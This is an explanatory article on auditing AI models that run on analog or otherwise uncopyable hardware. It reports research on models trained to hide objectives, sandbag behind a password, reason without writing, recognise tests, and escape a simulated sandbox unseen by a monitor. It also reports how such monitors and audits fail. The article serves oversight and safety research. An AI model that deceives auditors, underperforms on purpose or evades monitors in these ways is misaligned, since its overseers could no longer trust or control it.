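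An unknown change is much harder to find. In this example, it would raise the average squared deviation from 0.000900 to 0.000981, or 9%. An auditor could measure that rise across billions of cells, but would first have to know the chip's normal error to better than 9%, and that error varies between chips and grows with drift. The weights of the harmless fine-tuned models in Khilar's experiments had changed by only 0.06–0.11%. A 0.1% change shifts a typical weight by 0.0002, which raises the average squared deviation by less than 0.01%.

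An unknown change to the weights can be easier to detect if it is concentrated in one direction. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, random errors of 0.03 produce a largest singular value of about 2 × 0.03 × √4096 = 3.84. A change along a single direction starts to stand out when its singular value exceeds about half of that, or 1.92. The heavier fine-tuning has a total size of 0.009 × 4096 = 36.9, so it would be detectable even if only a tenth of that lay in one direction. The lighter fine-tuning has a total size of 0.82, so it would be undetectable even if it all lay in one direction. Zhong and Raghunathan's method could therefore work on a readback after heavy fine-tuning, but programming error could make it miss a backdoor from light fine-tuning.

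### What an auditor can compare the chip with

If a digital master copy exists, the auditor can hash, compare and scan it like any other digital model, but still has to establish that the chip matches it. The equipment that programs the chip can check the hash of the file it receives, and a readback can rule out other known models. Neither check would reveal a small, unknown edit made to the cells later, so the manufacturer also has to control who can write to them. Disabling the write circuits after programming would prevent such edits, but it would also prevent the manufacturer from refreshing the weights as they drift.

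If a model has an analog base and a digital adapter, a hash can verify the adapter exactly, but the base's weights must be read back from the hardware. The classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could screen the adapter because it uses only the adapter's weights. However, an adapter that compensates for hardware noise may look unusual, so the classifier should be trained on both harmless and poisoned adapters for the same hardware.

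A device trained in place has no approved file and no base model to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on a model's weights without a base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. The Microsoft scanner needs no reference either, but it works only on language models that can reproduce their training text, and nobody has yet trained a capable language model on a physical device.

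The manufacturer can still create a reference by measuring the device on the day it passes its tests. Read noise makes two averages of 100 readings differ by only about 0.0014, so a later change of 0.009 would be visible in a single cell if drift were small. Drift is small on an older device. Between one and two months after the last write, cells with drift exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 move apart by only 0.7%, or 0.0035 for a weight of 0.5. But if the device keeps learning while in use, its weights change legitimately, and the manufacturer can't use these measurements to tell learning from tampering.

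### Fingerprints of the chip itself

The small defects that make analog chips hard to copy also make them easy to recognise. Transistors and memory cells vary slightly from one chip to the next in ways that no manufacturer can reproduce. A security feature called a physical unclonable function uses these variations to identify a chip by its pattern of responses to a fixed set of test signals.

The programming errors can serve the same purpose. With the error sizes from the readback example, two single readings of one chip's deviations from its target weights would have a correlation of 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.01²) = 0.90. Two different chips with the same target weights would have a correlation near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 if the auditor measures 10,000 cells, so there is almost no chance of mistaking one chip for the other.

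A fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that the chip in a customer's machine is the one that passed a safety test, and a regulator could use it to track individual devices. It doesn't show how the chip behaves. A chip with a backdoor also has a fingerprint, and a fingerprint based on the transistors stays the same if someone loads a different model. A fingerprint based on programming errors changes, because rewriting the cells replaces the pattern. But rewriting 1% of the cells would lower the correlation only from about 0.90 to 0.89, so a small edit would go unnoticed.

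## Testing behaviour from inputs and outputs alone

An auditor who knows which model a chip holds still has to give the model inputs and study the outputs to find out how it behaves. This testing uses only the first of the eight operations, so it works on any hardware. It also measures the device in use, with its noise and drift, instead of a master copy.

A behavioural evaluation, like the acceptance test for chips, runs a set of prompts and scores the answers. The scores can mislead because a model may seem to solve a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports such cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. A fixed set of prompts also misses rare failures. If one request in a million causes a dangerous answer, 3,000 random requests have a 0.3% chance of including one, but a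 service that handles a million requests a day will give about one dangerous answer daily. In red-teaming, people or other AI models search for such failures by writing prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, studying the answers and trying again.

### What gradients add to the search

A search goes faster if the searcher can tell from each attempt what to change next. If the searcher has a score for how close the model came to failing, one backward pass gives the gradient, which estimates how that score would respond to a small change in each input number. Changing the numbers one at a time would take about four million runs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text the gradient only suggests candidates, which the searcher still has to test.

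Query-only search is slower and can also miss information. If the model returns only text, a firm refusal and a near failure may look the same. Token probabilities would reveal the difference, and a hybrid chip that chooses its tokens in digital logic could report them. The first two columns below follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), and the third is an inference from how the hardware works.

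| Technique | What the auditor needs | Chip without a backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets and manual red-teaming | Queries | Yes |
| Search guided by token probabilities | Output probabilities | If the chip reports them |
| Search guided by gradients | Gradients | On a master copy or digital twin |
| Study of internal mechanisms | Weights and activations | Partly, through the converters |
| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities | Permission and means to train | In an adapter, or by the device's own learning rule |
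| Review of data and documentation | The developer's records | Yes |

A developer with a master copy can use gradients to search it for prompts that cause failures, then try those prompts on the chip. Some of them won't work there, because noise changes borderline answers, and the chip may also have failures that the master copy lacks. Searching for kinds of request instead of exact wordings would help, because a category should be less affected by hardware noise than one finely tuned prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic described a method of this kind that searches for categories of user queries that reliably make a model act out of character.

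### The case against query-only audits

In January 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually only send queries, and Casper and colleagues gave four reasons why this is too little. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they miss backdoors. They can't examine parts of a system separately, so they may credit a model with a refusal that came from a filter in front of it. Their results depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Finally, explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have access to weights, activations and gradients, the ability to fine-tune the model, and records of how the developer built the system.

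*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about that specific system, whatever its inner workings, and the evidence accurately reflects how it would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than queries.

These positions are compatible, since evidence can be necessary but insufficient. The argument for queries is stronger on analog hardware, because even a perfect inspection of the master copy can miss a fault in the chip. The argument for inside access still holds, but a company can't share gradients that its device can't compute.

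### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested the value of inside access with an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw that other researchers have planted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and failed despite extensive efforts.

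Only one team played under the query-only condition, and the others had two advantages at once. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the game. Single agents won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Searching the training data doesn't depend on the hardware, so an auditor could also do it for a model running on an optical processor.

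When researchers made the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed its hidden objective, because it had been trained to conceal the objective only in the assistant's side of the conversation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this technique worked in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and that asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4%. In their own version, built from Llama 3.3 70B and trained to resist interrogation, both rates fell to nearly zero. A sparse autoencoder feature was still active where the model exploited the biases, but they did not test whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

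Querying did better in a larger comparison, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second AI model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. The three best tools all worked this way, and none used the model's internals. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

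This doesn't overturn the result of the 2025 game. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to follow up good evidence. In one case, autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator never tested for the hidden habit of faking solutions to coding problems. The gains from queries also came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the hardest group on demonstrations and then penalised confessions. The average success rate for this group was 22.2%, and no tool, even with inside access, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

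The internal tools in *AuditBench* read or changed activations during the audit and ran no backward pass through the audited model. This is encouraging for analog hardware, because an auditor could in principle use these tools at the converters of a hybrid chip.

Query-only audits work best on models that don't hide their aims or biases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how well query-only auditing worked.

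### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary text, so a monitor can read it whatever hardware the model runs on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called it a promising but possibly fragile way to detect an intention to misbehave. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested how much it helps monitors by giving models a secret side task. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because they already caught the model often without those summaries.

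The outlook for monitoring models by reading their reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

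AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without being told.

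In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, which lacked its usual safeguards, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

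Models also often consider that they may be under test, as Mythos 5.2 did in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation. This can change the results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing its thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

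Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Some of this access is possible on any hardware. The model's written reasoning is text, so the operator of an analog chip can edit it and let the model continue. But a model can also recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of test-awareness in its activations 6.5% of the time and in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Evaluators would need to read the activations to detect unwritten awareness and change them to suppress it.

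When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, an auditor with a GPU or a hybrid chip can examine its activations. If the processor is analog or optical from input to output, the auditor has only the model's answers and written reasoning. Both may be misleading at once if the model can recognise a test and plan without writing. This danger is probably small for the models that analog chips can hold today, because less capable models are worse at unwritten reasoning. But it gives designers a reason to keep some converters between the layers, so that auditors can read activations, before larger models arrive.

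### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that hides a dangerous ability during testing is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors could detect it. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, a second team could query the models and read their activations but couldn't train them or compute gradients, much like an auditor with a hybrid analog chip. After 160 hours, this team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers.

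In the second phase the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. Honest models sometimes improved too, so training was more useful for removing underperformance than for proving that a model was sandbagging. An engineer could train an adapter on an analog chip for the same purpose, but a device that learns without gradients might need more than one example.

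Noise offers a test that needs no training. Tice and colleagues reasoned that random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before they destroy the ability underneath. They added Gaussian noise to every weight, raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random patterns. The result is the improvement ratio,

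ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without added noise.

| Model and multiple-choice test | ξ, told to do its best | ξ, told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge | 1.03 | 1.56 |

The largest ratio is less impressive because Phi-3-medium started well below chance. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its starting score must have been below 9.8%, and guessing among four options scores 25%. Noise that only made its answers random would have raised its score at least 2.5 times. An auditor should also check that the noisy score is clearly above 25%.

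Honest models score slightly above 1 because the ratio uses the best of many noisy runs. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right on average, and noise turns 20 of the questions into coin tosses. Its score then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of 20 runs will usually be about 54, which gives a ratio of 1.08.

The test did much worse on the models from the sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. If both sets of ratios follow bell curves, a task where the model was underperforming would have a higher ratio than one where it wasn't only about 66% of the time. They judged the method unreliable. Their test differed from the original because they added the noise through low-rank adapters. But they had seen ratios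 of about 2 in models that were told to underperform, so the method probably works better on models prompted to underperform than on models trained to.

### Does a noisy chip help?

An analog chip is already noisy, but the test needs noise that an engineer can increase from a known starting point. If the largest weight is 0.1, the noise of 3.0% to 6.7% in the phase-change simulations of Li, Ferro and colleagues has a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.0067. The chip then starts between a third and two-thirds of the way through the range that Tice and colleagues tested. The variances of independent errors add, so adding noise of 0.004 to a chip that already has 0.003 gives a total of 0.005, and no amount of added noise can bring the total below 0.003.

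If sandbagging breaks down at a noise level of 0.002, the ratio measured on that chip could stay near 1 and the model would look honest. However, the hidden ability would already show in the model's ordinary score on the chip. A developer with a master copy can check for this by comparing its score with the chip's. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so a chip that clearly outperforms its master copy deserves investigation. Ten chips programmed from the same copy provide ten random noise patterns, though all at about the same noise level. The full test is easier on the master copy, where the engineer can start from zero noise and remove any added noise exactly.

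Retraining a model to withstand hardware noise may weaken the noise test, because it could make deliberate underperformance withstand noise along with the model's other behaviour. Running the test both before and after retraining would be sensible.

Rewriting the analog cells is a poor way to add noise because programming them introduces errors. If the chip has a digital adapter, the engineer can run the low-rank version of the test instead, adding the random changes to the adapter and deleting them afterwards. The analog cells still have read noise, so the engineer needs to repeat the test at each noise level.

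Rewriting the cells of a device trained in place at random could destroy the only copy of the model. If the device has converters between its layers, an engineer could instead add random numbers to the activations in digital logic and stop at any time. Researchers would first have to test whether this works as well as weight noise for exposing sandbagging, using digital models known to be hiding an ability.

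## Whether hardware that cannot be copied makes AI safer

A device trained in place is hard to audit because nobody can make an exact copy of it to test or restore. Some people see the same property as a safeguard, since a model that exists in only one machine can't be stolen as a file or spread to other servers.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that people designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly. This takes a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but it separates software from hardware, so the same model can run on many machines and outlast all of them. A computer that learns what to do could give up this separation. It could use very low-power analog circuits and learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own components without a good model of how they behave. Hinton calls this mortal computation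 because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

Suppose a device has to multiply its input by 4.6, and one of its amplifiers multiplies by 2.3 instead of the 2 its design specifies. Training on the device corrects for this by setting the next weight to 2. On a second device, whose amplifier multiplies by 1.8, the same weight multiplies the input by only 3.6 in total, which is 22% too low. A large network would contain millions of such adjustments. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) connects mortal computation with the view that learning and inference in the brain depend on each other and on the structure of the brain's circuits. A device built on that principle might never reach a finished state that an auditor could certify.

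An older device has to pass on what it has learned by training a younger one to mimic its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies can average their weight changes instead. If two identical copies each compute one update from different data, the average is the update that a single copy would have made from both sets. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton on the result: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". According to the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the advantage over people is a factor of millions.

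Averaging weights fails for devices that learned separately. Suppose two devices, each with two intermediate units, have learned to double their input. One uses only its first unit, with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 1, and the other uses only its second unit, with the same weights. The unused units have weights of 0. Averaging gives every unit an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.5, so the combined network multiplies by 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, which returns the input unchanged instead of doubling it.

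### The safety argument

Hinton compares two routes to intelligence but does not recommend mortal machines as a safety measure. He concludes that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control, and that the most urgent research question is therefore how to ensure that it never wants control. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body.

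The safety argument is an inference from his comparison. If digital models learn so much because they can share weights, machines that can't share weights should gain knowledge more slowly. A mortal model also couldn't escape by sending its weights to another server, and destroying its device would destroy the model.

Hardware that cannot be copied would make AI safer partly by making it less capable. In the *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. That was still true in 2026, so a developer who wants the most capable model has a strong reason to train it digitally. The analog chips now on sale don't provide this safety, because their models come from digital files that anyone with access can copy.

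### What the owner gives up

If a digital model behaves badly after an update, its developer can reinstall the previous version. A mortal device has no saved version to restore, so the developer has to train the harmful behaviour away, which may only suppress it. Tests that alter the model, such as reteaching it some removed facts to see whether others return, risk damaging the only copy. An owner may also hesitate to switch off and erase a device that behaves suspiciously if that means losing years of learning.

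Auditing takes far more requests when the hardware cannot be copied. It takes about 3,000 requests to show that a digital model's failure rate is below 0.1%, and the result can cover every identical copy. Testing 10,000 mortal devices to the same standard would take about 30 million requests. The developer could test a random sample instead. If 300 devices all passed, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty devices would be about 1%, or 100 of the 10,000. Any device that keeps learning would need another audit later.

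Mortal devices vary, so a prompt that defeats the safety training of one may not work on another, whereas it would work on every identical copy of a digital model. But an attacker who owns a device can search for prompts that work on it, and the developer can't fix every device with a single update.

### Copying at a price

The LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) replied in *Hinton* that Hinton overestimates how much mortality would prevent copying. An engineer could scan the chip with equipment used to examine processors, and a trained AI model could convert the scan into settings for another chip. Teaching the second chip from the first one's outputs would then correct some of the remaining errors. The copy would be inexact, because a system that has learned to use its own errors behaves differently on other hardware, but it might be better than one made by teaching alone.

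No one has tried this on a capable model, but the reply is plausible. It weakens the argument about theft more than the argument about escape. A thief who moves the knowledge into a digital model once can then copy that model freely, whereas a model trying to escape over a network would need someone to scan its chip.

the gears to ascension also expects most of the energy savings to come from computing in memory, which doesn't require mortality. Another commenter doubted that anyone would want a one-off, opaque device unless it cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary hardware. If they are right, few developers will choose mortal machines for economic reasons.

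Analog hardware doesn't always prevent pooling either. If a developer programs 1,000 chips from one master copy and lets them learn for a while, their units should stay in roughly the same order, so the developer could average the measured weight changes. Averaging would reduce an error of 0.014 in each measurement to about 0.0004.

### How fast teaching can spread knowledge

Training a new device on another device's outputs is slow, but the same outputs can train many devices. Büchel and colleagues used 20 billion tokens to train a noise-resistant copy of a small language model. That copy started with the original's weights, so a new device that starts without them might need far more. One device generating 10,000 tokens a second would take 23 days to produce 20 billion, and 1,000 devices would take 33 minutes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the text would fit in about 43 gigabytes.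 Once someone had saved it, they could use it to train any number of devices at the same time.

Combining what many devices have learned is harder. Suppose each of 1,000 devices has learned something different that takes an hour to teach. Each device would have to study for 999 hours, or about six weeks, to learn what the others know. Digital copies can combine all their changes in one averaging step. Teaching can therefore spread one model's knowledge with much of the speed of copying, but it is much less effective at pooling what many models have learned, which Hinton considers the decisive advantage.

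People can also search lessons in plain language for dangerous material before a student sees them, which is much harder to do with a list of weight changes.

### Devices that anyone might make

Hardware that cannot be copied can still spread widely if new devices are cheap to make. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) examines nanowire networks, which researchers make by placing a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. The wires land differently each time, so every device is unique. Electrical signals change how well the junctions between wires conduct, and can break or reconnect individual wires.

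Rager and Webster knew of no training method that relied on these two mechanisms alone. They expected developers to use physics-aware training, in which a digital computer calculates the updates. That computer would hold a model of the device, which could help safety researchers understand the device.

They are only partly reassured by current nanowire networks, which have mainly short-term memory. They think this makes long-term self-optimisation less likely, and they would be more concerned about networks with long-term memory. They would also be more concerned if kits let hobbyists make the devices without a specialised laboratory, because governments would then find AI development harder to monitor. If mortal devices became capable and cheap, the inability to copy one would do little to limit their number.

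Rager and Webster recommend paying the researchers who build this hardware to work on its safety, together with existing safety researchers. They answer the objection that the technology is developing too slowly to matter by asking for forecasts, since they knew of none. Another objection is that safety researchers could study simulations on ordinary computers, but they reply that large physical systems are often impractical to simulate. They also knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level.

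### Rules written for digital models

Most AI regulation assumes a finished model with fixed weights. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that this assumption doesn't fit neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by sending brief electrical spikes and may keep learning while in use. Regulators can't inspect a stable set of weights if the chip keeps changing them, and a developer can't fully document the training data in advance if the chip learns from its surroundings.

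Kashif and colleagues also object to rules based on the amount of computation, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk". Their main example, IBM's NorthPole chips, is weak. The chips ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 42 tokens per second per watt, compared with 0.58 for an Nvidia H100 GPU, but they processed 28 requests at once and the GPU only one. More importantly, it was an ordinary model with 4-bit digital weights that an auditor could inspect. The EU threshold counts training operations, so running a model on an efficient chip doesn't evade the rule. The objection is much stronger for a device trained in place, because physical processes perform much of the computation and there may be no digital operations to count.

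For chips that learn in use, Kashif and colleagues propose logging a weight-change ratio:

number of weights changed in a period / total number of weights.

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight. A log of these flags would show how many weights changed without revealing their values. Suppose a chip with a million weights normally changes 200 an hour. If it suddenly changes 50,000 in an hour, a monitoring system can restrict the chip until someone tests it.

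The ratio doesn't measure how large or important the changes are. A harmful edit to 100 weights would raise it only from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Drift also changes weights without triggering the flag. The ratio would work best on a chip whose learning is supposed to be off, because any flag there is a reason for a new audit.

Their wider proposals include classifying hardware by how easily it can be governed, building secure audit logs and energy limits into chips, and coordinating rules between countries. The classification would be useful even for analog chips that don't learn, because a regulator could ask for tests of individual chips if programming errors make them differ.

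### Hardware designed to be understood

Hardware might also make models easier to interpret. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, observe that GPUs move large amounts of data quickly, which encourages developers to build networks whose parts all interact. They contrast these networks with decision trees, which apply one simple rule at a time and let a person follow every step. If communication between distant parts of a machine were slow, each part would have to do more of the work and compute more complicated functions, and training would penalise unnecessary interactions between parts.

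This is an argument by analogy, with no hardware experiments to support it. The closest evidence Seet and colleagues cite is a software method that penalised long connections, which made small networks more modular but slightly worsened their performance. The brain is an awkward precedent because its communication is slow and localised, yet it is still hard to interpret. Seet and colleagues attribute this to the complicated functions neurons compute, and an artificial machine with very capable parts could have the same problem.

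Analog electronics do poorly in Seet and colleagues' comparison. The circuits communicate quickly and each part computes only simple functions, so models built for them have little reason to be more localised than models built for GPUs. Noise also makes it harder to identify which internal state caused an output. Seet and colleagues favour machines made of rigid moving molecules, partly because they can be simulated accurately with ordinary physics, but nobody can yet manufacture them practically. This preference conflicts with mortal computation because mortal computation gains its efficiency from properties that nobody has modelled well.

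### Weights fixed at manufacture

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, propose building a trained model's weights permanently into hardware. Losing one device would not destroy the model, because a factory could make another from the same design. They suggest releasing new hardware about once a year, roughly as often as developers release new versions of large models.

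The start-up Taalas has already built a digital chip, HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. It reportedly produces about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU and with a tenth of the power. Wright and colleagues propose doing most of the computation with light passing through patterned glass. They estimate that a trillion-parameter model would fit in a glass tube one metre long and one millimetre across, and use about 100 microjoules per inference, compared with 1 joule for digital electronics. No such device exists, and they warn that their cost estimates for the surrounding equipment may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

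Fixing the weights in hardware makes some attacks harder, because nobody can fine-tune the built-in weights after manufacture to remove refusals or add a backdoor. For a digital chip like HC1, one audit of the weights could cover every correctly made copy. Glass devices would need individual tests, because manufacturing errors would make them differ.

The same permanence prevents developers from correcting a model after release. If someone discovers six months later that it gives usable instructions for a dangerous procedure, the developer can't remove that knowledge from the fixed weights. Wright and colleagues expect most devices to work with programmable hardware that adapts them to particular tasks. The developer could use that hardware to filter requests and answers, but an owner who controlled it could remove the filter.

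Replacing flawed devices would be slow outside data centres. If customers keep their devices for four years and replace them at an even rate, three-quarters of the flawed ones will still be in use a year after a corrected version goes on sale. Developers should filter dangerous material out of the training data and finish safety tests before manufacture, because later fixes will be weaker.

### What inspection would cost

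A small programmable adapter could correct more than an output filter can, if designers gave it access to the model's layers. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which programmable memory cells were more than ten times as large as read-only ones. Li, Ferro and colleagues' adapter for Llama 3.1 8B had about 0.52% as many weights as the model. If both sets of weights had the same precision and programmable cells were ten times as large, the adapter would add about 5% to the area of the stored weights. With 16-bit adapter weights and a 4-bit base model, it would add about 21%. Both figures leave out the circuits that write and run the adapter, but a correction mechanism would probably still take far less space than making every weight programmable.

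Readout points let engineers use probes and patch activations. Wright and colleagues assume that each number entering or leaving their optical device takes 100 picojoules. At that rate, reading 10,000 numbers at one point along the trillion-parameter tube would take about 1 microjoule, or 1% of the estimated energy per inference. Amplifying the light to make up for what the detectors absorb would add to this. In an electronic array with 256 columns, a spare column for one probe would add 0.4% more cells and one converter, but the probe could check only for the property the engineer had chosen. Builders may have their own reasons to add ports, since Rager and Webster list the shortage of working input and output ports among the obstacles to controlling nanowire networks.

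A master copy is cheap to store. At 8 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte. Storage becomes a serious expense only at the far larger scales that Wright and colleagues consider. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters, for example, would fill an exabyte of solid-state drives costing many millions of dollars. A bigger drawback is that the device can't rely on peculiarities of its hardware that the copy leaves out, so it loses some of the efficiency Hinton hoped for.

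A master copy also brings back the risk of theft. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the copy on a secured digital system and selling only devices whose weights are difficult to read. The model would then be hard for customers to copy, but the developer could still test it, correct it and program replacement devices.
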